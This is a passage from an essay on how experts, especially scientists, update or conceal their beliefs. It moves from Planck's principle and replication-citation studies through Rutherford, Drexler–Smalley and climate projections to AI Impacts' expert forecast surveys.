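David Hull, a philosopher of biology, tested both claims in 1978 with Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond. They took 67 British scientists who were adults when Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859 and looked for when each accepted that species evolve. About three quarters had done so within ten years. Deaths can't explain this, because these were the same people throughout. Those who held out were older on average, but age explained less than a tenth of the variation in acceptance.

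The converts may have conceded less than this suggests. Many of Darwin's contemporaries accepted evolution but doubted natural selection, his explanation for it, so a scientist could count as a convert and still resist the most original part of the theory.

Diamond later found that age was only weakly related to whether scholars accepted cliometrics, the use of statistics and economic theory to study history. In 1988, Peter Messeri found that older geologists had adopted plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's outer shell consists of moving plates, sooner than younger ones, which is the opposite of what Planck described. This fits the herding theory if young scientists have more to lose by being wrong alone, though one case isn't enough to confirm it.

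All three theories won acceptance, and two of them transformed their fields. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) point out in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* that scientists lose a lot by ignoring such a theory once it appears. They suspected that eminent scientists have more influence over ordinary research, where the evidence is rarely so decisive.

### What happens to a field when a star dies

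To test this, Azoulay and colleagues compiled a list of 12,935 elite life scientists, chosen for their funding, citations, patents or prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. Their median age at death was 61, and about two in five died suddenly.

The researchers took each paper that a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, and used a database of medical research to find other papers on the same subject. They treated each set as a small subfield, which gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields built the same way around papers by stars who were still alive. The starting papers in both groups came from the same journals and years, and the living stars were similar in age to those who had died.

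After a star died, their former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, relative to the comparison group, while everyone else published 8.6 per cent more. The number of papers by these other scientists that ended up among the most cited 1 per cent of all papers rose by about 38 per cent, but the number in the least cited quarter did not rise. Most of the extra papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield before, though few were beginners. They worked on the subfield's usual questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere.

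Azoulay and colleagues think this lends credence to Planck's quip. But newcomers can enter a field without anyone in it having refused to accept evidence, and several of their other findings fit Planck's version badly:

- Only three of the 452 stars had recently sat on the panels that review government grant applications, and another three had edited journals, so few can have kept rivals out directly.
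- The newcomers' papers did not generally overturn what the subfield already believed.
- The newcomers did not publish more overall. They had moved from other topics.
- Most of the effect came from stars who died relatively young. In the subfields of older stars it was small and uncertain, which is odd if science is waiting for stubborn old people to go.

Outsiders' papers rose by about 13 per cent where the star had been heavily cited and 4 per cent where the star had been cited less. The researchers infer that outsiders avoid a subfield because they don't want to challenge a famous person in it. If so, some of the reluctance is among a theory's potential supporters, and not only among the opponents Planck blamed. A star's former co-authors may also keep outsiders away after the star's death. Fewer outsiders came in when those co-authors had influence over grants or journals, though the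 differences were not always statistically reliable.

These data don't show what a star scientist thought of any particular piece of evidence. Outsiders might have stayed away even if the star had been entirely open to persuasion.

### Asking psychologists before and after

In a study published in 2021, McDiarmid and colleagues tested whether scientists change their minds by asking them about their beliefs before and after they saw new evidence. They used four large replication projects, in which many laboratories repeated published psychology experiments to see whether they got the same results. *Pscyologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beleifs After Replication Evidence* (2021), a University of Alabama thesis on this research (the misspellings are in the library's record), reports 1,096 participants, all psychologists.

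The participants read summaries of the original results before the replications were complete. They estimated the true size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, meaning larger than a tenth of a standard deviation. They gave new estimates after the replication results came in. The researchers then used Bayes' rule to calculate how far the participants' beliefs should have moved.

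The psychologists did change their minds, about as much as they had predicted but less than the Bayesian calculation required. They fell short both when a replication should have made them more confident and when it should have made them less confident. Tetlock's forecasters, by contrast, readily took credit for their successes and resisted acknowledging only their failures. The psychologists also did not criticise replications more harshly when doing so would have protected their existing beliefs. Those with a personal investment in an effect did not detectably resist more than others, and those who scored higher for intellectual humility changed their minds only slightly more.

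Even the shortfall may be reasonable, because the calculation assumes that people trust the replication. Suppose a psychologist gives an effect a 60 per cent chance of being real. A sound replication would have a 5 per cent chance of finding nothing if the effect is real, and would be certain to find nothing if it isn't. (These figures are invented.) When the replication finds nothing, her odds should fall from 1.5:1 to 0.075:1, a probability of about 7 per cent. Now suppose she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the replicators botched the experiment, in which case they would have found nothing whether or not the effect was real. The probability of finding nothing if the effect is real is then 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2, or 0.24, and her odds fall only to 0.36:1, or about 26 per cent. Someone who expected her to reach 7 per cent would think she was stubborn, but she may only doubt the replicators.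 Her 20 per cent estimate may not be fair, though, and could be self-serving.

This is the best evidence that scientists weigh unwelcome results fairly, but the participants were answering a survey, and most of them presumably had little at stake in the effects in question. Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, doubt that the finding would hold where researchers have invested a lot in a claim and have to defend it publicly. They also note that people who know they are being studied may behave unusually well.

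### What researchers go on citing

Hardwicke and colleagues looked instead at what researchers wrote in their own papers. They chose four psychology claims that large replications had strongly contradicted. The first, ego depletion, is that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. The second, facial feedback, is that adopting a smile makes things seem funnier. The other two are that reminders of money and glimpses of the American flag each shift people's political attitudes. For ego depletion, Hardwicke's team tracked both a famous early study and a later computer-based one, because the replicators had adapted their method from the later study.

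| Original study | People in original | People in replication | Original effect | Effect in replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion, 1998 | 67 | 2,141 | 2.05 | 0.04 |
| Ego depletion, 2014 | 26 | 2,141 | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| Facial feedback | 92 | 2,124 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Money | 30 | 6,333 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Flag | 70 | 4,896 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The effects are in standard deviations, except for facial feedback, which is in points on a rating scale.

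The researchers read 604 papers that cited the original studies and judged whether each cited them favourably. For facial feedback, favourable citations fell from 88 per cent in the year before the replication to 78 per cent afterwards, and unfavourable ones rose from none to 7 per cent. For the 1998 ego-depletion study, favourable citations barely changed, going from 79 to 77 per cent.

Only about a fifth of the papers that cited that study in 2017 mentioned the replication, and the share was no higher in 2019. For the facial-feedback study, the share rose from 13 to 41 per cent. By contrast, nearly nine in ten papers that cited the 2014 ego-depletion study also cited the replication. The 2014 study had far fewer citations than the 1998 study, and the people who cited it may have followed the dispute more closely.

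Sixty papers cited an original study favourably and also cited its replication, so their authors knew about the contrary evidence. Thirty-one of these papers gave a reason for keeping the favourable view. Hardwicke and colleagues also counted the arguments in papers less favourable to the original, and found 58 in all. Forty-five appealed to differences in method or to special conditions that the effect might need, 11 cited other evidence for the effect, and two questioned the replicators' competence.

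The arguments in these 45 papers are auxiliary assumptions of the kind Duhem described, and some may be correct. About half of the papers also reported new data, so at least some of their authors did more than make excuses. Few had an obvious personal stake. Three of the 45 papers included an original author, and nine included a past collaborator of an original study's first author. The 29 papers that cited the replication but sided with the original without giving a reason are harder to excuse.

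Citations are a poor measure of belief, however. People copy references from older papers, and many who left out the replication may never have heard of it. Hardwicke and colleagues also deliberately chose four prominent cases, so their percentages don't describe psychology as a whole. But broader studies found similar results. *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* examined 95 replications, most of them unsuccessful, from a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments. It found little sign that citations to the originals changed. In 2021, Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy also included studies from economics and general science journals, and found that papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that succeeded. Both studies had only a few years of data.

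Individual psychologists can update their views quite well when shown the evidence, but the literature continues to mislead new researchers. Von Hippel (2022) compares this to old maps that showed nonexistent places until explorers had wasted expeditions looking for them.

### What scientists expect an admission to cost

Some scientists who see the contrary evidence may keep quiet because they fear for their reputations. The signalling models assume that a public reversal makes an expert look less able. Two surveys have tested whether scientists judge each other that way.

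Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, gave 281 published scientists, mostly psychologists, a story about a failed replication. Half imagined that the finding was their own and that they were proud of it, and the other half imagined that it was a prominent finding by someone else. In the story, another laboratory tries twice to repeat the result, fails, and publishes and blogs about it. The original scientist responds online, either admitting they were probably wrong or saying the effect still seems real.

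Participants then rated the damage to the scientist's reputation from 1 (least) to 5 (most), on questions such as whether people would refuse to work with the scientist or suspect them of dubious methods. Those who imagined the finding was their own predicted how other scientists would react, and averaged 2.87. Those who judged someone else gave their own reactions, and averaged 2.24. The gap is large, about one standard deviation.

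When participants judged someone else, scientists who admitted the error fared better than those who stood by their result, scoring 2.09 against 2.38, where lower is better. Participants who imagined themselves in the story expected almost no difference, at 2.85 and 2.90. On one set of questions, they expected an admission to make others more suspicious of the scientist's remaining work, but people judging someone else were slightly more suspicious of scientists who refused to admit the error.

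*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016) asked 4,786 American adults similar questions. Participants rated a "Researcher X" who had published an interesting result, then rated X again after each of several things that might happen next. The table shows how some of these events changed participants' opinion of X, in standard deviations.

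| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else repeated the result successfully | +0.27 | +0.28 |
| X failed to repeat it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| X failed to repeat it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| X moved on to other questions without checking | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Respondents rated X as equally able whether X published evidence against X's own result or someone else confirmed it, but they rated X as more ethical in the first case. When another researcher failed to repeat the result, X's standing fell if X criticised the replication, and rose if X agreed that the original might be wrong or ran a new study into why the results differed. Smaller samples of 428 students and 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers, though the researchers were more forgiving of X for moving on.

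These findings are compatible with Falk and Zimmermann's model, in which observers think less of experts who reverse themselves unless everyone can see why they changed position. In both surveys, the observers knew about the contrary evidence. An expert who changes their mind because of a private doubt, or after rereading old data, may not get the same reaction.

Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage from a failed replication, but this assumes that participants reported their own reactions honestly. People find it easier to say that other scientists would gossip about a failed replication than to admit that they would do so themselves. *The Reproducibility Movement in Psychology*, a later study of whether a researcher's gender affects such judgments, suggests that the fear may be justified, since people in Ebersole and colleagues' survey did think less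 of a researcher after a failed replication. The surveys are more convincing in suggesting that admitting the problem after a failed replication does less harm than denying it.

### Scientists who have admitted mistakes

The psychologist Matthew Vess published a finding about anxiety in relationships and sensitivity to temperature. Two attempts to replicate it failed, and the journal offered him space to reply. Ebersole and colleagues report that he declined, wrote that he was dismayed by the results, and called the critics' interpretation fair and reasonable. They find it hard to imagine that this harmed his reputation, which is plausible, but they present no data on it.

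In the Loss-of-Confidence Project, Julia Rohrer and colleagues invited other psychologists to explain publicly why they no longer believed one of their own published findings. The team published 13 of these statements in 2021. It also surveyed about 300 scientists from various fields, and 44 per cent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, but few of them had ever said so in public. The survey is a rare direct measurement of the gap between what experts believe and what they say. But the participants were volunteers, so the figure for scientists in general could be quite different. Scientists may also stay silent for reasons other than fear for their reputation, such as thinking a minor paper isn't worth correcting or not wanting to embarrass a co-author.

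Retractions, in which a journal formally withdraws a paper, provide evidence about real reputations. Susan Feng Lu and colleagues (2013) found that after a retraction, citations to the authors' earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9 per cent a year relative to similar papers by other people. There was no such loss when the authors had reported the error themselves.

Pierre Azoulay, who was first author on the study of dead stars, found a similar pattern with Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger in 2017. After a retraction, citations to an author's earlier papers fell by about 10 per cent relative to a comparison group. Eminent scientists lost more citations than others when the retraction involved misconduct, but not when it was due to an honest mistake.

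Both studies suggest that other scientists distinguish error from dishonesty, which is consistent with the surveys. But scientists who report their own mistakes may also have been more careful in the rest of their work. If so, their other papers continued to be cited because the work was good, and reporting the mistakes may have made no difference.

A retraction can put scientists' careers at risk as well as their citations. In 2025, Shahan Ali Memon, Kinga Makovi and Bedoor AlShebli published a study of what happens to authors' careers after a retraction. Many stopped publishing, especially if they had little experience or the retraction had attracted a lot of attention. Those who stayed later formed more collaborations than similar authors without a retraction. The study covers retractions of all kinds, and some of these authors would have left research anyway, but studies that track only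 the citations of those who stay will miss the heaviest losses.

### Why a live dispute may cost more

Scientists deciding whether to admit a mistake can only guess how much it will hurt their reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg think they overestimate the harm. If so, they will stay silent when they could safely have spoken. But the surveys probably understate the harm of admitting a mistake in a real argument.

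In the stories, the evidence is already in and one response is plainly more reasonable than the other. In real disputes, experts usually face embarrassment much earlier, when a few results have gone against them and informed people still disagree about what those results mean. An expert who concedes at that stage may look weak to people who think the old view is still defensible. Fetterman and Sassenberg describe experiments from the 1970s in which Robert Cialdini and colleagues had people watch a brief argument that ended with one side giving in. The onlookers thought less of the person who yielded, but the winner thought more of that person. Fetterman and Sassenberg point out that the losers gave in with little resistance, which may have made them look easily led.

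The survey participants also had nothing to gain or lose. Ebersole and colleagues say their study didn't cover what happens when rival camps have formed around a finding. An expert who then admits being wrong may please the rival camp but anger their own, which employs them. Even an imagined stake had an effect in Fetterman and Sassenberg's study. Scientists who had just pictured a failed replication of their own work rated replication as slightly less important than those who had pictured someone else's.

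People also don't always reward what they say they admire. Ebersole and colleagues asked participants to compare a scientist whose results were boring but certain with one whose results were exciting but uncertain. Far more of the researchers called the first the better and more ethical scientist, but far more also expected the second to have a better chance of getting and keeping a job. If they are right about their profession, a scientist could earn colleagues' respect by withdrawing an exciting result and still lose a job to someone who hasn't checked an exciting result of their own.

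Fetterman and Sassenberg suspect that the effects they found, including the advantage of admitting an error, would be larger in real life. That could be true of a single finding that another laboratory has publicly failed to repeat. It is less likely for a position that an expert has taught for twenty years, because students, co-authors and funders may have based their own work on it. Neither survey asked how such people would react.

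## How fields protect their public image when a technology is new

When a technology is new, a whole field's reputation can be at stake. Its members need money and public trust before they have many results to show, and one colleague's frightening or extravagant claim can hurt all of them. Experts may therefore choose their words to protect the field as well as themselves.

Fields can protect their public image through boundary work, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for scientists' efforts to separate real science from what they present as speculation or pseudoscience. Gieryn (1983) argued in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* that drawing this line brings scientists authority and jobs, keeps both from people they call pseudoscientists, and helps scientists fend off political interference. In a later book, *Cultural Boundaries of Science*, he studied disputes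 over phrenology, cold fusion and organic farming, and found no criteria that always separate science from everything else.

If Gieryn is right, a scientist who calls a claim "science fiction" is telling listeners where they want to draw the line between science and non-science, and listeners still have to find out whether the claim is false. But scientists also draw this line to keep out nonsense, so boundary work isn't a sign that they are wrong.

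### How silence makes a worry look rare

Fields can also protect their image if enough members keep quiet, even when no one attacks an outsider. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference. He defines a private preference as what a person would express "in the absence of social pressures" (quoted in Econlib's *The Prevalence of Preference Falsification*). Experts can do the same with beliefs, for example by telling a reporter that a risk is negligible when they privately think it is serious.

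When many people do this, each may conclude that hardly anyone shares their view. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *The cultural evolution of pluralistic ignorance* (Gavrilets, Karl and Gelfand, 2026) uses a mathematical model of it to explain why people often underestimate support for climate action and women's rights.

In an invented example, 40 of a field's 100 researchers privately think their technology could be dangerous. The 40 differ in how many colleagues they need to see speaking out before they will. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* calls a list of people ordered by this number a threshold sequence. Here, 3 will speak whatever happens, 12 will speak once they see 5 others doing so, and 25 will speak once they see 15.

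Only the three speak, because nobody else will join them until at least five have spoken. Colleagues who take silence for lack of concern conclude that 3 per cent of the field is worried, though 38 per cent of the 97 silent researchers are worried too. To a worried researcher, the three may seem like cranks, which makes joining them less attractive. New students learn that serious people don't discuss the subject. A journalist who rings five researchers at random has an 86 per cent chance of hearing no worry, compared with 7 per cent if everyone were candid.

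Suppose two of the twelve retire, stop caring what their colleagues think, and speak out. That raises the number of openly worried researchers from three to five. The other ten then join them, which makes fifteen, and the last twenty-five follow. All forty are now openly worried, although nobody has learned anything new about the technology. Outsiders would probably assume that alarming evidence had come in.

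In a field where worry is respectable and scepticism isn't, sceptics would likewise keep quiet, and the danger would seem more widely accepted than it is. People also stay silent for innocent reasons, such as having no opinion, and outsiders can't tell whether fear is the reason without asking them anonymously.

*Threshold Disclosure* (Bursztyn and Fasnacht, 2026) describes an experiment at the University of California, Berkeley, in which people voted on whether transgender women should take part in women's sports. Making the votes public nearly doubled abstentions and reduced support for the stigmatised option. When voters could set a threshold that determined whether and when their own vote would become public, these distortions disappeared, and about a third of the individual votes still became public. A scientific society could use this threshold method to poll its members about a technology.

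However, a poll may not be enough to change what people say. In the model by Gavrilets and colleagues, accurate information about other people's views works best where social norms are loose. Where norms are strict, it helps more to reduce what people lose by speaking up.

### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

Ernest Rutherford, whose laboratory had caught out Pettersson's assistants in the dispute over flashes on a screen, made the best-known dismissal of a new technology. On 11 September 1933 he told an audience in Leicester that anyone who expected a source of power from the transformation of atoms "is talking moonshine", according to the *Times* report that Today in Science History reproduces. Nine years later, a team led by Enrico Fermi ran the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction in Chicago. People have cited the remark ever since as a warning about eminent scientists, and the computer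 scientist Stuart Russell has applied it to AI.

The physics blog Backreaction (2011) defends Rutherford. When he dismissed atomic energy, he was discussing John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton's new accelerator, which fired protons at atoms and was hopeless as a source of power because it used far more energy than it released. A version of the remark in the *New York Times* also ruled out atomic energy only with the means and knowledge of the day, but *Nature* left that qualification out of its summary.

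Rutherford was right on the narrow reading. The broader claim also depended on the assumption that nobody would find a way into the nucleus that took less energy. His colleague Chadwick had discovered one the year before, the neutron. Nuclei repel protons because both are positively charged, but a neutron has no charge. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech and, by his own account, soon thought of a chain reaction, in which a neutron makes an atom release two more neutrons, which do the same to other atoms.

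Rutherford had reason to sound discouraging about atomic power. After his laboratory split the atom, a newspaper called *Reynolds's* announced on his authority that the electrical power available to humanity might be multiplied by 160. New Zealand Geographic's *The importance of being Ernest* suggests that he and his colleagues would probably have preferred a more sober outlet. A blunt denial would distance the laboratory from promises it had never made, a form of boundary work directed at hype rather than alarm.

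Rutherford may also have taken the possibility more seriously than he let on. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he feared that people would release the energy in the nucleus before they had learned to live in peace. The historian John Jenkin, in *Atomic Energy is "Moonshine"* (2011), argues that Rutherford privately suspected the research might matter for defence and advised a senior official, Maurice Hankey, to keep an eye on it.

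If so, what Rutherford said in public differed from what he said in private, but it isn't clear by how much. He could consistently have thought that no known method would work and that the government should watch for a new one. In public, he may have been playing down a danger, or he may have been talking only about accelerators.

The argument over what a careful scientist should say sharpened in 1939, after German chemists split uranium. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility". When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it.

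Szilard also wrote, in a passage Bengio quotes in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative but disagreed about what that meant. Fermi thought it meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Szilard therefore wanted physicists to stop publishing results that Germany could use, and Fermi at first resisted.

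The two men could have agreed on the ten per cent. Fermi was following a rule about assertion, which is not to claim what one hasn't shown. Szilard was following a rule about action. Bengio credits Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, with the point that caution means different things in scientific inquiry and in decision-making. "Remote possibility" was a respectable thing to say in a physics department, but it would have misled an official who had to decide whether to worry. The number would have served both. (The story comes from Szilard, who was proved right, so Fermi's side may have lost something in the telling.)

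### Drexler and Smalley

Eric Drexler helped to inspire nanotechnology, but his warnings alarmed others in the field. His 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described molecular assemblers, devices that would build things with atomic precision by bringing reactive molecules together in the right positions. Drexler thought assemblers could make almost anything without pollution, but he also warned that those able to copy themselves would threaten life on Earth.

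The chemist Richard Smalley read the book in 1991 and later said that it had led him into nanotechnology. He won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for helping to discover fullerenes, a form of carbon, and became a leading advocate of a US national research programme. He also came to believe that assemblers were physically impossible. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), an introduction to four letters between the two men in *Chemical & Engineering News*, reports that Smalley also thought speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it.

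Smalley originally argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of what they held. Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. He said an assembler would bring molecules together without them, like enzymes, the proteins that drive reactions in living cells.

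Smalley then asked what kind of chemistry this would be. He argued that enzymes work in water, so they can't make anything unstable in water, and that nothing in biology can make steel or a crystal of silicon. If the assembler worked without water, Drexler would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler replied that his design was a factory with no enzymes or cells. Conveyors and mechanical arms would hold molecules apart until they were in position, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. He referred Smalley to the calculations in his 1992 book *Nanosystems*.

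Smalley was not satisfied. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very few reactions would work reliably this way.

Smalley's fingers objection did little damage to the design Drexler was defending. His objection about the list of reactions was much better, because Drexler had theory and simulations but no working system. Smalley then weakened his case by writing that Drexler must implicitly agree the idea could not work, since he had offered no working strategy.

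The New Atlantis (2004) took Drexler's side and wrote that nobody had been able to sustain a scientific case against him, though the lack of a refutation doesn't show that an unbuilt design is sound. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council gave the idea the kind of independent review Drexler had been asking for. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would be able to do, and recommended experiments. Nobody has built an assembler, as Smalley expected, but that also fits Drexler's complaint that people mistakenly believed it was impossible and that this was holding the work back.

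In his last letter to Drexler, Smalley moved from chemistry to schoolchildren's fears. He had just spoken to about 700 pupils near Houston and read 30 of their essays. Nearly half assumed that self-replicating nanobots were possible, and most of the writers were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children", he wrote. By then Drexler was describing factories without roaming nanobots, so Smalley was partly responding to Drexler's 1986 book.

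The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, says that Smalley feared for government funding. The institute is hardly neutral, but Baum's account is similar. As with Kelly's example of Cebes, the motive does not make Smalley's argument about the chemistry wrong. But it is a reason to ask whether he was equally strict with hopeful claims about nanotechnology, whose benefits he thought almost limitless. He may have been, since the benefits he had in mind did not require assemblers.

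Drexler was also arguing about the field's image. He warned Smalley that false claims of impossibility would not calm the public and would expose other researchers to a backlash. He also argued that the dangers made vigorous American research essential.

In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) describe Drexler's and Smalley's letters, and the magazine's role in the debate, as boundary work. They argue that the magazine's journalists helped turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two irreconcilable positions, which attracted readers and influenced policy. Assemblers were presented as either sound engineering or a fairy tale. The magazine published no letter from anyone who thought that a few of the proposed reactions would work but that it was too early to say how many.

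Smalley may have misjudged the public as well. According to Physics Today's *The larger world of nano*, American and European attitudes to nanotechnology differed from what nanoscientists and policymakers believed. In 2007 Dietram Scheufele and colleagues reported that American nanoscientists were more worried than the public about new pollution and health problems from the technology. If that was typical, scientists who played down risks to prevent a panic were trying to calm people less worried than themselves.

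### Whether climate scientists understate

Nobody could test the machines that Drexler and Smalley argued about, but climate scientists have been publishing projections since the late 1980s, so we can check which way they err. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues claim in *Climate change prediction* (2013) that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They argue that because scientists value restraint and objectivity, a dramatic conclusion feels unprofessional to them, so they demand more evidence for it than for a dull one.

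Their main evidence comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In 2001 it projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but the actual rise from 1993 to 2006 was 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank faster than the models had simulated, and the projections left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release.

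The IPCC's 2007 report projected that sea level would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 metres by 2100. This range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because the available models of it had proved unreliable. Some scientists soon published estimates of up to two metres. Several of the report's authors told the researchers that they had made the best judgment possible at the time. By Fermi's standard that is fair, since they declined to give a number they could not support. But the report could have called its range a probable lower bound. A town planner who saw only the range might think 0.59 metres was the worst case.

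Brysse and colleagues also describe what can happen to scientists who sound an alarm. In February 1992 NASA warned that a large hole might open in the Arctic ozone layer that spring. The late winter was warmer than expected, and no hole appeared. The *Washington Times* accused the agency of creating a panic for ideological reasons, and a scientist at another government agency implied that this was "Chicken Little" research. A NASA spokesman said the agency would put out no more press releases until it had a complete story. A comparable Arctic hole formed in 2011.

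Ozone researchers who later worked with the IPCC seem to have learned from this. Jonathan Shanklin, who helped discover the Antarctic ozone hole, said in an interview that scientists' private best guesses for many climate scenarios were worse than those in the published report, though this is one man's impression of his colleagues.

Other writers have explained the pattern differently. The climate modeller James Hansen at first attributed it to fear of being wrong. The economist Ross Garnaut thought scientists didn't want to stray far from their peers' estimates, as in the herding models. Brysse and colleagues reply that either motive should produce errors in both directions. A third explanation is that climate sceptics frighten scientists into caution. Brysse and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole explanation. In the 1980s, no industry or political party had a stake in whether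 a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, yet many palaeontologists resisted the idea, partly because it seemed too sensational.

The dinosaur case shows that scientists can dislike dramatic explanations without outside pressure, though not that they were unreasonable to do so. A high standard of proof can delay the acceptance of true ideas. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, Svante Arrhenius first estimated the warming from carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus. But the same standard also keeps out many sensational ideas that are false.

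The record on climate is also more mixed than "least drama" implies. Roger Pielke Jr., whose analysis Brysse and colleagues discuss, found that the IPCC's first report had projected too much warming and sea-level rise. In 2010, the IPCC withdrew a claim from its 2007 assessment that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035. But that error was in the volume on impacts, and Brysse and colleagues looked mainly at the volume on physical science.

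In 2013 John Fyfe and colleagues found that the world had warmed less than half as fast over the previous twenty years as climate models had simulated. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and colleagues ran a longer test, covering 17 projections of global temperature published since 1970. They found that 14 matched what happened, after adjusting for differences between the emissions and other influences the modellers had assumed and those that occurred. So temperature projections show little sign of being consistently too high or too low. The case for understatement is stronger for sea level and ice, where the science was least settled and authors had the most discretion.

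Journals may also push scientists to make their findings more dramatic. In 2023 the climate scientist Patrick Brown published a study of wildfires in *Nature*, and a week later said that he had deliberately left out causes other than climate change because editors prefer that story. *Nature*'s editor replied that the reviewers had raised those other causes and that Brown had argued against including them. Brown's admission also drew attention he did not want. According to a profile in Grist, he hesitated over an invitation to a national interview because he feared being bullied into arguing that climate change is a hoax. Scientists who see opponents use a colleague's admission in this way have a reason to keep their own doubts within the field.

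### How often experts are wrong about a new technology

People quote Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power because it turned out to be wrong. Correct dismissals are much less memorable, and hardly anyone cites the rejection of cold fusion as an example of experts' good judgment. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced in Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists had rejected the claim within months, after many laboratories failed to reproduce it. Gieryn treats the dispute as boundary work, and some physicists were certainly scornful, but they also seem to have been right. A team funded by Google spent several years looking again and reported in 2019 that it had found no evidence of the effect.

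Such forgetting can badly distort the record. Suppose experts dismiss 100 claims and are right about 95 of them. If people remember four of the five mistakes and only one of the successes, then 80 per cent of the dismissals they remember were wrong. (These figures are invented too.)

Experts also promise too much. In 1954, 21 years after Rutherford's speech, Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter". The next year the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. So the history of nuclear power alone includes examples of experts both underestimating and overestimating a new technology.

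Smalley once said that scientists who call something possible are probably underestimating how long it will take, and that they are probably wrong when they call something impossible. Drexler later quoted this back to him. Testing Smalley's claim requires a list of forecasts collected without regard to how they turned out.

George Wise made such a list for *The Accuracy of Technological Forecasts, 1890-1940* (1976). He collected 1,556 predictions that Americans published in those years and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions that things would stay the same were as accurate as predictions of change. This is evidence against the second half of Smalley's saying, although predicting no change is a weaker claim than calling something impossible. Knowing the particular technology made no difference to accuracy, and Tetlock later found much the same for specialists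 in politics.

The evidence better supports the first half of the saying. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. A panel that checked the list for Richard Albright in 2002 judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, although about 80 per cent of those in computing and communications had. Kahn and Wiener were enthusiasts, however, and specialists can underestimate progress. Jing Meng and colleagues reported in 2021 that energy experts had mostly underestimated how far the costs of technologies such as solar power would fall.

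These studies don't yield a single base rate for how far to trust an expert who dismisses a new technology, because the rate depends on the field, the deadline and who is forecasting. They do suggest that we shouldn't presume either dismissals or promises to be right. Wise also found that people predicted the effects of technologies less accurately than the technologies themselves. That is a reason to be equally cautious about forecasts that AI will cause a catastrophe and assurances that it won't.

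## How AI experts' forecasts have moved as the evidence came in

Wise had to collect the predictions he studied from old publications. Forecasts about AI are easier to track, because several groups have asked experts for dates and probabilities since 2016, and some of those dates have passed. Any discussion of the experts' motives should start with how far their forecasts have moved and how accurate those forecasts were.

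### One survey, four times

The longest record comes from AI Impacts, a Californian research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all the questions in the third edition matched those in the first two, so new wording can't explain much of the change in the answers. Researchers completed the fourth edition in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article about the fourth edition, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

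One question is when there will be an even chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Researchers | Response rate | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | about 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 |

The forecast date moved by only about a year between 2016 and 2022, although language models improved greatly. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2023 the date had moved 13 years earlier. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved too. AI Impacts reports that researchers now expected AI to write a bestselling novel by about 2030, which more than halved the wait they had predicted a year before, and to automate their own jobs about 25 years sooner than they had predicted. As a group, AI researchers do revise their forecasts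 after a surprise, but they seem to have needed a product anyone could try before they revised them much.

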